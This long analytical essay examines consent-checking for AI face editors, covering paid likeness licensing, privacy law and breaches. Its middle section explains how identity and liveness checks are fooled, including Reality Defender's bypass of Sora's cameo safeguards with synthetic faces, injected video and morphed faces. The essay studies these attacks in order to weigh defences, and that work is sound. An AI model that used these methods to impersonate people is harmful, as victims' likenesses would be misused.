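Some people let others use their likeness in exchange for money or attention. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul opened his Sora cameo to everyone in October 2025, and viral videos soon showed him giving make-up tutorials and robbing a convenience store. He threatened on TikTok to sue the people spreading them, while clumsily applying make-up as a joke. The next day he announced that he was an investor in OpenAI and "the first celebrity NIL cameo user" (name, image and likeness). He also said the videos had drawn more than a billion views in six days.

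It is unclear whether Paul was paid for the use of his face. Siegler (2025) thought the announcement suggested a deal but made clear that he was guessing. Paul is an investor whose career depends on publicity, so he stood to gain from videos that would only have embarrassed most people. That makes his example a poor guide to what an ordinary user should allow. Altman planned to make money from cameos, and Scientific American described a possible market in which owners of a likeness would set rules and prices and collect a fee for each use.

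China now has something like that market, mostly for very short drama series watched on phones. The sites pay $15 to $700 for a face, according to reporting by the news outlet Rest of World, cited in The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*. Producers browse the faces by age, gender and type. About 300 people had agreed to license their image on ActID, a site in Shenzhen, but two productions had used only about ten faces between them, at 99 to 500 yuan an episode. New Claw, in Chengdu, sets a minimum of 500 yuan an image so that users don't undercut each other. The faces start as still photos, though most buyers want them for video.

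Few people earn much from licensing their likeness. The model Wang Jinlin joined ActID in May 2026 and told Sixth Tone in October that no studio had asked for her face. Producers mostly want celebrities, and for minor parts they can invent a face for free. Wang sees the site partly as protection, since it should flag unauthorised uses of her portrait. According to Money.bg's *Лице назаем*, ActID monitors for such uses, puts people in touch with lawyers and helps them manage their contracts. If these services work, they may be worth more to most users than the licensing fees.

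Paid licences differ most in how long they last. The retired actress Joey Wang licensed her appearance in her twenties and thirties to a video game company for three years, reportedly for a seven-figure sum, with limits on how the company could use it. Dai Zongqi, a working actress who had gone weeks without a job, received an offer of 500 yuan for one year. In the bulk deal, the producer pays 10,000 yuan for 50 faces, or 200 yuan each, and may use them forever. The actor You Benchang authorised an AI drama to use his likeness and voice before he died. The permission continued after his death, but because he gave it himself, it doesn't raise the question of whether his family could consent for him.

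A producer who has paid for a face can fairly resist withdrawal, because removing the lead from a finished series could make it worthless. A fixed term protects both sides better than a right to withdraw at any time, provided the contract also limits the content, but many contracts apparently don't. According to the lawyer Li quotes, one authorisation may allow a buyer to use a face in several productions, train models on it or pass it on to other companies. Yile Deng, a Beijing lawyer who handles such cases, told Rest of World that the terms are often too vague to show who will use a likeness or why. Digital Trends' *AI dramas need actors* adds that even a clear agreement can't guarantee that every buyer will behave once the files have left the platform.

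People who sold their likenesses to avatar companies outside China have made similar complaints. The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025) reports that fees ran up to a few thousand euros, and that some people who needed money quickly signed contracts full of legal jargon without fully understanding them. Payment can make permission less free as well as less clear, since someone without work is in a poor position to refuse.

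A Guangzhou lawyer interviewed by Tang recommends a written agreement that states the scope, duration and context of the AI use, bans uses such as pornography and false advertising, and sets compensation for breaches. These terms would fill in most of the five fields, but an actor needs some bargaining power to get them. A director who wanted to license Dai's face offered her a standard contract and refused to go over the terms when she asked.

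## How the checks are fooled, and how often

Someone who wants to edit Ruth's photos without her permission has four ways around an own-face rule. They can enrol her face in their own account (a false enrolment), or hope the software mistakes her for the person they did enrol (a false match). They can also use her account, or make her pass the checks for them. Which of these is realistic depends on how well they know her and how much they stand to gain.

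### Who would try, and what they need

Suppose a classmate has pictures of Ruth from social media and perhaps an evening to try to fool the checks. The classmate's face probably won't match Ruth's photos by accident, though the chance is higher if the two are alike. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports on a test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in which the median system made about 11 times as many false matches between demographically similar people as between random pairs. The easiest route is to use Ruth's unlocked phone. Otherwise the classmate needs a false enrolment, which means getting the service to accept a moving, speaking imitation of her.

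A former partner who knows Ruth's passcode can edit her pictures in her own account without faking anything, because they match the face enrolled there. People also share accounts willingly, for example to split a subscription, and then everyone with the password can edit photos of the person whose face is enrolled. A partner who still lives with Ruth can pressure her into doing the scan herself, and no check on her face will reveal the pressure.

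Fraudsters are after money and usually want a face that people trust. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely reported case in which a finance worker authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. A payoff that large can justify a lot of preparation, and well-known people appear in hours of footage that a fraudster can copy.

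An organised seller makes pictures of whomever the customer names. A money launderer can use a bank account in almost anyone's name, but an editing account verified with a stranger's face can't be used to edit photos of Ruth. The seller therefore needs a separate false enrolment for each victim, which costs more and leaves more traces. But a seller who has found a method that works can offer it to the classmate, who might never have fooled the check alone.

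### Reality Defender's test of Sora

The best-known test of false enrolment took place within 24 hours of Sora's launch, when Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake-detection software, tried to enrol other people's faces in the cameo feature. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, writes in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* that the team imitated company bosses and entertainers using public footage from earnings calls and media interviews. Sora required users to turn their heads, speak numbers and say that they weren't impersonating anyone. The synthetic faces and voices passed all of these checks, and Colman writes that "every attempt succeeded."

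He does not give the number of attempts, so the test is good evidence that people could beat Sora's check, but not of how often they would. If the true success rate were only 37%, three attempts would still all succeed about 5% of the time. Ten successes in ten attempts would, by the same 5% standard, rule out any rate below about 74%.

Colman also reports that Reality Defender's own detector flagged all the fakes with over 95% confidence, and he ends by inviting readers to buy it. He gives no results for genuine selfies, so his test doesn't show whether the detector can tell them from fakes.

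OpenAI did not deny the result when TIME asked about it. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to get past the protections, and reports that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Colman told TIME that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI and Colman's company each have an interest in how difficult the attack appears. If it is as difficult as OpenAI suggests, it is mainly a concern for people whom a fraudster would bother to imitate, but if Colman is right, a classmate could carry it out.

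Nobody can repeat the test now that OpenAI has closed Sora. Google's avatars, which also work in still images, start from a recording made with similar prompts. The Sora result is therefore some reason to worry about them, but it doesn't measure their weaknesses.

### Attacks shown to the camera

Government tests provide the counts missing from Reality Defender's account, although they cover a different kind of attack. At NIST, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on images of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine users, as reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack in still images. The best algorithm differs between rows, so no single algorithm achieved all of these results.

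| Attack | Attacks missed when the algorithm refuses 1% of honest users | Honest users refused when the algorithm misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Every algorithm was worse at detecting prints and screens when the edges of the print or screen and the attacker's hands were out of view. Some algorithms had presumably learned to detect a tablet's frame as well as signs in the face. NIST named only the attacks that several developers detected well. To stop 99% of type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm would have had to turn away a fifth of honest users.

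The NIST test used stored images, so it left out active checks, special camera hardware and injected video. DHS has tested complete systems on phones. An earlier round tested 21 systems with 600 genuine attempts and 1,200 attacks on three smartphone platforms, according to *IDLive® Face* by the vendor ID R&D. The best passive system, from Paravision, accepted 3.3% of attacks and refused 0.3% of honest users. Its combined error rate was 3.6%, compared with 8.5% for the runner-up, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo*, which is based on the company's announcement.

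DHS then ran a second competition, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, and the liveness results came out in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only three of the six active systems and one of the 12 passive ones accepted few enough attacks to meet DHS's minimum standard. Paravision's passive system was again the best of its kind, accepting 1.7% of attacks and refusing under 0.5% of honest users. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of honest users and took 23 seconds on average. Another active system, which Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* attributes to Identy.io, accepted no attacks but refused about 6% of honest users.

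A system can block difficult attacks and still fail against simpler ones. DHS sorted its attacks into classes A, B and C, with C the most specialised. A passive system from the company Aware blocked every class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the minimum standard for blocking attacks, so Aware's must have let through too many of the less specialised attacks.

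### Synthetic faces made in real time

A convincing synthetic face can pass a liveness check and a face match at the same time. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains that the fake matches the victim's photo because it copies the victim's features, and can turn its head when prompted because it copies the attacker's movements. Both checks work as designed, but neither tests whether software made the face.

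Face matching alone does little to stop a good enough imitation. In *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns* (2021), researchers photographed 128 volunteers and projected their faces onto a three-dimensional model. Face-comparison services from Face++ and Amazon accepted over 90% of the projected faces. The test measured whether the services recognised the volunteers, which is the purpose of face comparison, so the result mainly shows how much depends on the liveness check.

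Commercial liveness checks did badly a year later. *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested services from six vendors with fakes made from a single photo of each victim. Five of the vendors offered a passive video check, and the researchers tried fakes of 40 victims on each. The most successful method got more than 40% of its fakes through every service and more than 90% through one. Most of the services did not look for synthetic faces. One service that did look for them accepted about 60% of the fakes made by one method but only 37% of genuine videos. The genuine videos came from a research collection, so users of the vendor's own app may pass more often.

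Random challenges, which should make old recordings useless, barely helped. Three of the four services that asked for spoken digits did not check that the lips matched them, though one of them claimed to. Asking for more digits made no difference. On one of the two services that asked for head movements, up to 80% of the fakes passed the whole check. Software that generates the face and voice on request can respond after it receives the challenge.

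These results are old, and the vendors confirmed them at the time, so the services have probably changed. Firc and colleagues more recently tested a research system rather than a commercial one. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions. In 36 they appeared as themselves, and in 72 they imitated a total of 24 people, using a real-time synthetic face injected in place of the camera's picture. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

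Even if the sessions were independent, two out of 72 would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%. The same six people appeared throughout, so the sessions were not independent, and all six were from one broad ethnic group. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were.

The researchers' most useful finding is that their detector worked better when users performed challenges. While users held still, it gave the attack a more suspicious score in about 88% of possible pairings of an attack with a genuine session. When the researchers averaged its scores over several random actions, the figure rose to about 99%. This is consistent with the 2022 study, because the older services mostly checked whether the requested movement had happened, which a synthetic face can usually manage. The newer system examined the face for flaws during the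 movement, when the imitation is harder for software to maintain.

Turning the head appeared to make fakes easier to detect, though with so few people the researchers couldn't be sure. Smiling or raising the eyebrows showed no clear benefit, and covering part of the face made one of the two kinds of fake harder to detect than when the user sat still. Responses were also slower in attacks, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the kind of fake, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. But the times overlapped too much for a service to refuse people on speed alone, and genuine users who are elderly or have a slow connection could be just as slow.

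### What each defence leaves open

Trusted camera hardware could counter injected video by attaching a digital signature to each recording, so that the service could confirm that the video came from the camera and hadn't been changed since. Ordinary phones don't reliably do this, and Ngan and colleagues warn that software can't readily tell a virtual camera from the real one on a personal device. TIME reports that some Canon and Sony cameras and Google's Pixel 10 already support Content Credentials, which attach information about a picture's origin. The service would still need a liveness check, because a signature doesn't show whether the camera filmed a live person or a screen. Requiring such hardware would also shut out people with older phones.

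Detecting virtual cameras is easier to introduce because it needs no new hardware. The method that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested covers both a picture an attacker manipulates on demand and a face swap over the attacker's own camera feed, as long as the video arrives through a virtual camera. Attackers can also simulate a whole phone, tamper with the app's software or interfere with its connection to the service, according to Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*. The phone's movement while someone takes a selfie is another possible clue. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) investigates this and notes that hardly anyone has studied it as a security measure.

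Synthetic-face detectors examine the picture, so they can work regardless of how the attacker delivers it. Like other liveness models, they often do worse on fakes that differ from their training examples. Comparing the recording with a trusted photo of the same person may help, but a selfie editor that doesn't require an identity document has no such photo when somebody first enrols.

Checks that add an identity document can also be fooled. In another part of the rally, DHS tested seven systems for checking identity documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none was robust and only one met the security target. The photo on a document may also be a morph, a blend of two faces that can match both people. If an account's reference picture were a morph of Ruth and her classmate, the account might accept photos of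 either. In a talk covered by Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026), NIST's Mei Ngan showed that leading algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago but are little or no better at resisting morphs. A live scan makes this attack harder, because the blended face would also have to appear live.

Limiting retries only helps if the check is good. If a check accepts 2.8% of attacks, an attacker with three tries has about an 8% chance of enrolling, assuming the tries are independent. If it accepts 60%, the chance is about 94%, and most attackers would get in on the first or second try.

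A block list of public figures doesn't protect Ruth, and it has to make an exception for celebrities who want to use the service. OpenAI made one in Sora for those who had recorded a cameo, so somebody who falsely enrolled a celebrity could also get around the block. It would be safer to hold any new enrolment that resembles someone on the list until staff have contacted that person. Block lists can also fail when a prompt describes someone without naming them. The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* describes a test by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, in which Sora blocked President Zelensky's name but at least once produced a lookalike from a vague description. NewsGuard couldn't repeat this in mid-October 2025.

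Human reviewers can notice an odd story or a string of similar accounts, but they may be no better than software at judging a face. In 2022, Li and colleagues found that some fakes that looked obviously unreal to people still passed the automated checks, so reviewers would have helped. But in October 2025, the former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank told TIME that spotting deepfakes by eye was "becoming nearly impossible". Reviewers can also be dishonest. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require identity services to guard against collusion by their own staff and to train those who deal with applicants to recognise signs of fraud.

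None of these defences helps much when the attacker has Ruth's phone or has frightened her into cooperating. For an edit that changes her clothes or body, the editor could require a new liveness check and compare the result with her enrolled face. That would stop a former partner who has her password but isn't with her. It would not stop a partner who makes her sit in front of the camera, and if it took 23 seconds, like Idemia's, it would be tiresome to repeat for minor edits such as a new haircut. Delaying the release of the edit and letting her cancel it from another device might give her a chance to act once he has left the room. A private way to report coercion would also help, provided the service did not then send a notice to the shared phone.

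### Does "spoofable" settle the matter?

A critic could reasonably argue that the checks aren't worth having. Attackers have beaten them, the fakes are getting better, and the people most determined to cause harm are the most likely to get through, while every honest user has to record their face. On this view, an attestation at least takes little effort and isn't presented as security.

The argument is based only on the attackers who beat the check and leaves out the people it deters. Many people who would falsely tick an attestation box, which takes a second and no skill, would not attempt a false enrolment. That takes preparation and a deliberate attempt to impersonate someone, which is much harder to explain afterwards as a misunderstanding.

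Suppose 1,000 people want to edit a photo of somebody who hasn't agreed. Of these, 900 would give up if it took more than a few minutes, 90 would spend an evening on it, and 10 are skilled and determined. An attestation might put off 100 people who dislike lying, so 900 would go ahead. Live enrolment and face matching would stop everyone unwilling to spend more than a few minutes. If half of the 90 persistent people and all 10 skilled ones succeed, 55 get through. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a check can fail against half or more of the people who seriously attack it and still prevent most of the misuse that an attestation would allow.

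The critic has two good replies. First, a false enrolment has to work only once. After that, every photo of the victim matches the account, and the attacker can edit any number of them without another liveness check. Three hours of preparation spread over 100 pictures is less than two minutes each. Second, the casual users may start to use false enrolments too. If a seller offered them cheaply and 200 of the 900 bought one, the total would rise from 55 to 255, which is still well below 900 but much less impressive.

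The disagreement between Colman and OpenAI over a tenth-grader's abilities therefore matters more than whether the test succeeded. Firc and colleagues partly support Colman, estimating that a convincing synthetic face takes minutes to set up and needs only one public photo. But getting that face accepted is harder than making it. Their own system, which checked for synthetic faces during random movements, stopped 70 of 72 attacks. A clever schoolchild may well be able to fool a weak check, but fooling a good one probably still takes more than most classmates would attempt.

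The two methods also stop different people. An attestation mostly helps users who hadn't thought about consent and would respect it once reminded. Verification adds protection against casual liars, including most classmates who don't have the victim's phone. It also makes more work for a fraudster and raises a seller's costs with each new victim, although either may turn to a tool without checks. It adds almost no protection against a former partner with the passcode, who may be the person Ruth has most reason to fear.

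Verification is still worth keeping even though attackers can fool it, but a service shouldn't treat a verified account as permission for every edit. It could allow new haircuts and backgrounds after an enrolment check that a skilled attacker might fool, and still refuse sexualised edits of anyone, including verified users. It could also pay outsiders to attack its enrolment check and publish the results with the number of attempts. NIST recommends periodic independent testing of this kind for identity services.

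### When a false enrolment looks like consent

A false enrolment leaves what looks like much stronger evidence of consent than a falsely ticked box does. If Colin ticks a box to say he has Ruth's permission to make a picture of her, and she later complains, the service can see that he made the claim and that nobody checked it. If he instead fools the identity check and enrols as Ruth, the record appears to show that a live person with her face followed the prompts, agreed to the terms and approved the edit. A moderator who trusts that record may conclude that Ruth consented and has changed her mind, or that she is the impostor.

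The controls meant to protect Ruth also go to the impostor. Someone who had falsely enrolled her in Sora would have seen every video of her, including drafts, and could have let every user of the app make videos of her. Ruth herself would have seen these videos only by chance. If the service refused duplicate faces, she might also have been unable to enrol, because her face would already have had an account.

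Services that verify consent therefore need a way for people to challenge an enrolment without access to the account. NIST requires identity services to take reports from people who believe they are victims of fraud, investigate those reports, and offer redress that is easy to find and use. When Ruth complains, a photo editor could first freeze the disputed account so that nobody can use it to make more pictures while staff investigate. It could then ask her for a new live scan and a document or a video call. Staff could also check how old the account is and whether its device had enrolled other faces.

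An attacker could abuse the freeze by complaining about Ruth's genuine account to lock her out. But a few days without a photo editor is a much smaller harm than a few more days of unauthorised pictures, so it makes sense to freeze first, keep the freeze short, and limit repeated complaints from someone whose earlier ones proved false. If Ruth turns out to be right, the service should withdraw every permission the impostor granted and treat the pictures made under them as unauthorised, even though its records show that someone with her face consented.

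## What the checks cost in privacy

To settle a dispute over who enrolled Ruth's face, a service needs the enrolment recording, details of the device and the pictures made with the account. Keeping more of these records makes her complaint easier to judge, but it also exposes more of them to theft and to reuse by the company.

### What the editor collects

Ruth's enrolment leaves the editor with a video of her face and whatever is behind her, a voice sample and a face template. A service that checks legal names also takes a passport or driving licence, which adds her date of birth and sometimes her address. After that, the editor may log each edit with the photo, the instruction, the result and the time.

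The request log may be the most revealing of these. Over a year, Ruth might ask to see herself with no hair, in a headscarf and with a beard. Someone who read the requests could guess, perhaps wrongly, that she is ill, religious or questioning her gender. Any photo editor that keeps its users' pictures has a log like this, but someone reading it can't be sure whose face is in them. An own-face rule removes most of that doubt, because every photo the editor accepted matched her template.

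A face template, like a password, lets a service recognise an account holder. The account holder can change a leaked password in a minute, but replacing a leaked template doesn't make the stolen copy useless. Even if the service switches to a new recognition model and computes a new template, a thief who has the old template and can run the old model could still pick the account holder out of new photos, because their face hasn't changed.

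Ruth's face isn't secret the way a password is, because anyone who has seen her profile picture knows it. A stolen face template may therefore be less useful than a stolen password for getting into her account, especially if the service requires a live scan. The bigger danger is that a thief could use the template to find her in other pictures, or to link an account she opened under a nickname to her real name.

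Services can also protect passwords in a way that doesn't work for faces. They usually store a hash, a scrambled version from which a strong password is hard to recover. When Ruth logs in, the service hashes what she typed and checks that the result matches the stored hash exactly. But two photos of her almost never produce exactly the same template, and ordinary hashing turns slightly different inputs into completely different results. The service therefore has to store her template in a form it can compare with new ones.

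The enrolment video is more useful to an impostor than the template because it shows Ruth turning her head and speaking digits, which is roughly what the next liveness check will require.

### What Google, OpenAI and ByteDance disclose

Google publishes the most detail about how it handles these recordings. It stores those used to make Gemini avatars in the user's Google Account and those used to make YouTube avatars with the user's channel. It deletes either kind after three years without use. According to Google, users can see when and where they created an avatar and which services they have used it in. People they share an avatar with can't open the original recording.

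When YouTube launched its avatars, it said it used the selfie and voice data only to create them, PetaPixel reported. But Google's *Your data and using AI features on YouTube* states that Google may also use the recordings, and data derived from them, for security and to improve safety across its services.

Google promises not to train its generative models on the recordings "except to address abuse or harm". The exception could be narrow, such as teaching a model to refuse abusive requests, but Google doesn't define it.

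Different rules apply to the pictures people edit. Under Gemini's default settings, Google keeps prompts and uploaded photos for 18 months and uses them to improve its services, including by training generative models. Human reviewers look at some chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a photo of a face can identify someone without a name attached. Ruth's enrolment recording has more protection from training than a snapshot of her that a classmate uploads to Gemini.

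Users can turn off the setting that saves their activity, but Google's notice in October 2026 said it would still keep their chats for 72 hours. Google's *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app* announces that this period will increase to around two months, as part of a change meant to make Gemini safer. The same update lets people keep their history while opting out of training.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated three weeks after Sora closed, still lists Sora characters among the content that users provide. OpenAI may use such content to train its models unless the user opts out. It removes deleted data within 30 days unless it keeps the data longer for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company will permanently delete all data associated with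 Sora after any final period for exporting it, but the page gives no date.

ByteDance compares later uploads with the verified face, so it must keep the scan itself, a template or something else to compare them with. ComfyUI's announcement does not specify what ByteDance keeps or for how long, so it neither confirms nor rules out permanent storage. The visual effects producer who commented on the announcement expected actors to refuse because a company they had no relationship with would hold their face data permanently.

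| | Google avatars | OpenAI's Sora characters | ByteDance's check, as ComfyUI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | In the Google Account or YouTube channel | With the user's other content | Something comparable with later uploads |
| Deletion on request | Yes, with no deadline given | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Not stated |
| Automatic deletion | After three years without use | After Sora's closure, with no date given | Not stated |
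| Training of generative models | No, except to address abuse or harm | Allowed unless the user opts out | Not stated |
| Access by others | Human reviewers, and third parties under Google's general policy | Suppliers, and authorities in some cases | Not stated |

The companies disclose least about face templates. OpenAI's list of the data it collects doesn't include biometric data, but OpenAI may still have computed templates. Google's terms cover "data derived and generated from your recordings", but Google promises to delete the recorded selfie and voice data without saying whether it deletes the derived data at the same time.

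### Protecting strangers means analysing their faces

Ruth agreed to all this when she enrolled, but the classmate whose photo she uploaded did not. This creates a difficulty for any own-face rule:

1. The service must refuse edits of people who haven't given permission.
2. To do that, it has to tell whether the face in an upload is the uploader's.
3. To tell, it computes a template from the face and compares it with the enrolled one.
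4. When the photo shows a stranger, the service computes a template of someone who never agreed to it.
5. The service therefore protects strangers by analysing their faces without permission.

If analysing a face without permission is itself a wrong, the service wrongs people in order to protect them.

The argument doesn't apply to every way of protecting strangers. A ban on all real faces, like Jimeng's, needs no comparison but also stops Ruth from editing her own photos. A service could instead accept only selfies taken in its app during a liveness check, but that would exclude her beach photo and every other photo already on her phone.

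The conclusion is also less damaging than it sounds, because an editor without an own-face rule analyses the stranger's face too. It has to turn the picture into numbers to change it, and Google also uses its Lens software to work out what is in images attached to Gemini prompts. If someone uploads the classmate's photo, an unchecked editor processes her face and then alters it, while an editor with the rule stops after processing it. The rule adds a list of numbers designed for recognising her, so the objection has to be about that list.

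Supporters of face matching can reply that the service holds the list only in working memory, compares it with only one enrolled face, and deletes it immediately.

Deleting templates immediately greatly reduces what a thief could take. Of the million uploads to the hypothetical editor, 100,000 showed someone other than the uploader. If those 100,000 arrived evenly over a day and the service kept each template for two seconds, it would hold only two or three of them at any moment. If it received that many every day and kept each template for 30 days, it would hold three million.

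But deleting the template achieves little if the service keeps the photo, because software can compute the template again in seconds. A service that relies on this reply should delete the refused photo as well. It may want to keep the photos as evidence, for example to investigate a user who has tried photos of 40 classmates. A count of refusals would preserve some of that evidence without the faces. Users can't confirm the deletion themselves, so they have to trust the service or an independent auditor.

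Comparing the photo with a single face limits what the service learns. It finds out that the woman in the photo isn't Ruth, but not who she is, whereas searching a whole database might identify her. This limit depends on the company's choices, because the same face templates would work in a search. A company that later wanted to find banned users could search the templates without asking anybody for a new recording.

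A match can also reveal who is in a photo. Someone who got into Ruth's account could upload a picture of an unnamed woman at a protest, and a match would suggest that the woman was Ruth. The software might confirm a suspicion when the photo is poor, though people who know Ruth could often recognise her without help.

The replies reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. Most people would probably accept a two-second comparison if it kept them out of a stranger's edited picture, and the comparison seems to do little harm if the service really deletes everything, but nobody asks them. Meta also assumed what people would accept when it launched Muse Image, though its assumption mainly helped other people use their photos. The assumption behind an own-face rule is at least made for the benefit of the person in the photo.

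### European law: explicit and free consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives biometric data extra protection under Article 9. A photo of a face counts as biometric data only when software processes it in a specific way that allows or confirms the person's unique identification. Computing a template for face matching probably qualifies.

Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception for a photo editor is explicit consent. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to PPC Land's *Google users who delete their selfie video lose access to some features*.

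Ruth can give explicit consent at enrolment if the editor tells her about the face matching and she agrees by a clear action. She must also be free to refuse without suffering for it. PPC Land raises this issue about Google's selfie videos, because people who delete one may lose access to some features. Whether their consent is free depends partly on whether those features need the video. The case for requiring face matching is fairly good for an own-face editor, since it can't apply its rule without comparing faces. The case would be stronger if people who refused could still use the editor for something, such as repairs that leave every face unchanged.

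Spain's data protection authority fined the airport operator AENA in November 2025 for not adequately assessing the risks of facial recognition before using it. PPC Land interprets the decision to mean that a company must make this assessment even when it has valid consent.

The classmate in Ruth's upload hasn't consented, and Ruth can't consent for her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, discussed a similar case in its guidelines on video devices, adopted in 2020. A hotel uses facial recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the cameras have to analyse every guest to find them. The Board considers this unlawful unless all the other guests have consented.

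Unlike the hotel, an own-face editor compares each face with only one other, and it does so to protect the person in the photo. But if the Board's reasoning applies, the editor would need the classmate's explicit consent before running the check that shows she isn't Ruth.

A service may find it easier to legally justify editing a stranger's face without checking whose it is than to justify the check. When Gemini users in Europe provide other people's data, Google processes it on the basis of "legitimate interests", which doesn't require those people's consent. Article 9's rules on biometric data have no general exception for legitimate interests. A regulator might be more lenient about a momentary comparison that finds no match, but relying on that would be risky.

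### Illinois law and Zellmer v. Meta

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints, and it lets individuals sue. A company must publish a written policy on keeping and destroying the data. Before collecting it, the company must inform the person in writing and get a written release. Since 2024, an electronic signature has been enough for the release, so Ruth could sign on her phone while enrolling.

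The Act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if they are higher. The 2024 amendment also limits a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data from them in the same way. In the invented example, if 4,000 of the 100,000 photos of strangers each showed a different Illinois resident, and a court found a violation for each resident, the damages would still be $4 million for negligence or $20 million for recklessness.

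People have already sued AI companies under the Act. Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* describes a claim that OpenAI took facial geometry from photos scraped from the internet to train its image generator DALL-E, without the required policy, notice or release. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* lists a second case, which users brought against Prisma Labs. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports on a similar suit, which accuses Nvidia of collecting voiceprints from public recordings. These are accusations, so they show the risk of being sued but not how courts will rule.

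The classmate can't sign a release before Ruth uploads her photo. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never had a Facebook account, but friends had uploaded photos of him. To suggest tags, Facebook computed a "face signature" for each face in a photo and compared it with the stored templates of some of its users. Zellmer argued that Facebook needed his written release to do this.

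The trial judge ruled for Meta, reasoning that the Act couldn't sensibly require a company to get consent from people it had no relationship with. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, because the Act also protects people who aren't customers, but it still ruled for Meta. In its view, the Act doesn't cover data that can't identify a person. The evidence showed that Facebook's face signatures couldn't identify anyone on their own, and Zellmer hadn't produced evidence to the contrary.

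The maker of an own-face editor could make the same argument about the classmate. The editor computes numbers from her face, finds that they don't match Ruth's template, and discards them. Its comparison is, if anything, more limited than Facebook's, which compared each face with the templates of many users.

However, the decision depended on evidence about Facebook's system, and another plaintiff might show that a different company's numbers can be used to identify people. An editor that kept the classmate's template and compared it with later photos would have a weaker defence. Illinois state courts also don't have to follow a federal court's reading of an Illinois law.

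The ruling also does not help with enrolled users, whose templates are made to recognise them. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action by its Illinois users over the same feature.

### Where Gemini avatars are unavailable

Google doesn't offer Gemini avatars in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and it doesn't say why. Their absence doesn't show that the law there forbids them.

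Google lists image editing among the Gemini features it provides under EU and UK data protection law. Someone in Paris can therefore upload and edit an ordinary photo of themselves, but can't create a verified avatar or share one with a friend. Google says selfie videos are also unavailable in some regions, which it doesn't list on its help page.

### What thieves have taken from identity checks

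Tea, an app on which women in the United States shared warnings about men they had dated, disclosed in July 2025 that intruders had obtained about 72,000 images. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete verification selfies after the check, but it still had these images in an old storage system.

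In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. The breach involved an outside company that handled customer service. The attackers claimed to have taken far more, but Discord disputed this.

These cases apply only partly to editing photos of one's own face. In both, the thieves took pictures rather than face templates, and neither company was checking who could edit a photo. An editing service that doesn't collect identity documents can't lose them in a breach. Two breaches also don't show how likely another one is, because most companies that check identities don't appear in the news.

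The documents exposed in the Discord breach came from appeals, and an own-face editor also needs an appeals process, for people who find that someone else has enrolled their face. If one user in a thousand had to show a document in such a dispute, a service with ten million users would collect 10,000 documents, even if it required none at enrolment. The service should keep these documents out of its ordinary customer service system and delete each one when the dispute ends.

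Tea's breach is a reason to be wary of promises to delete photos. A photo editor's promise to discard strangers' photos after comparing them requires the same kind of trust, and the people in those photos don't know about the promise.

A breach of Ruth's editor could expose more than either of these did. A thief might get her enrolment video and pictures she made but never meant to share. She could pay to replace a stolen passport, but she couldn't change her face if the video were stolen.

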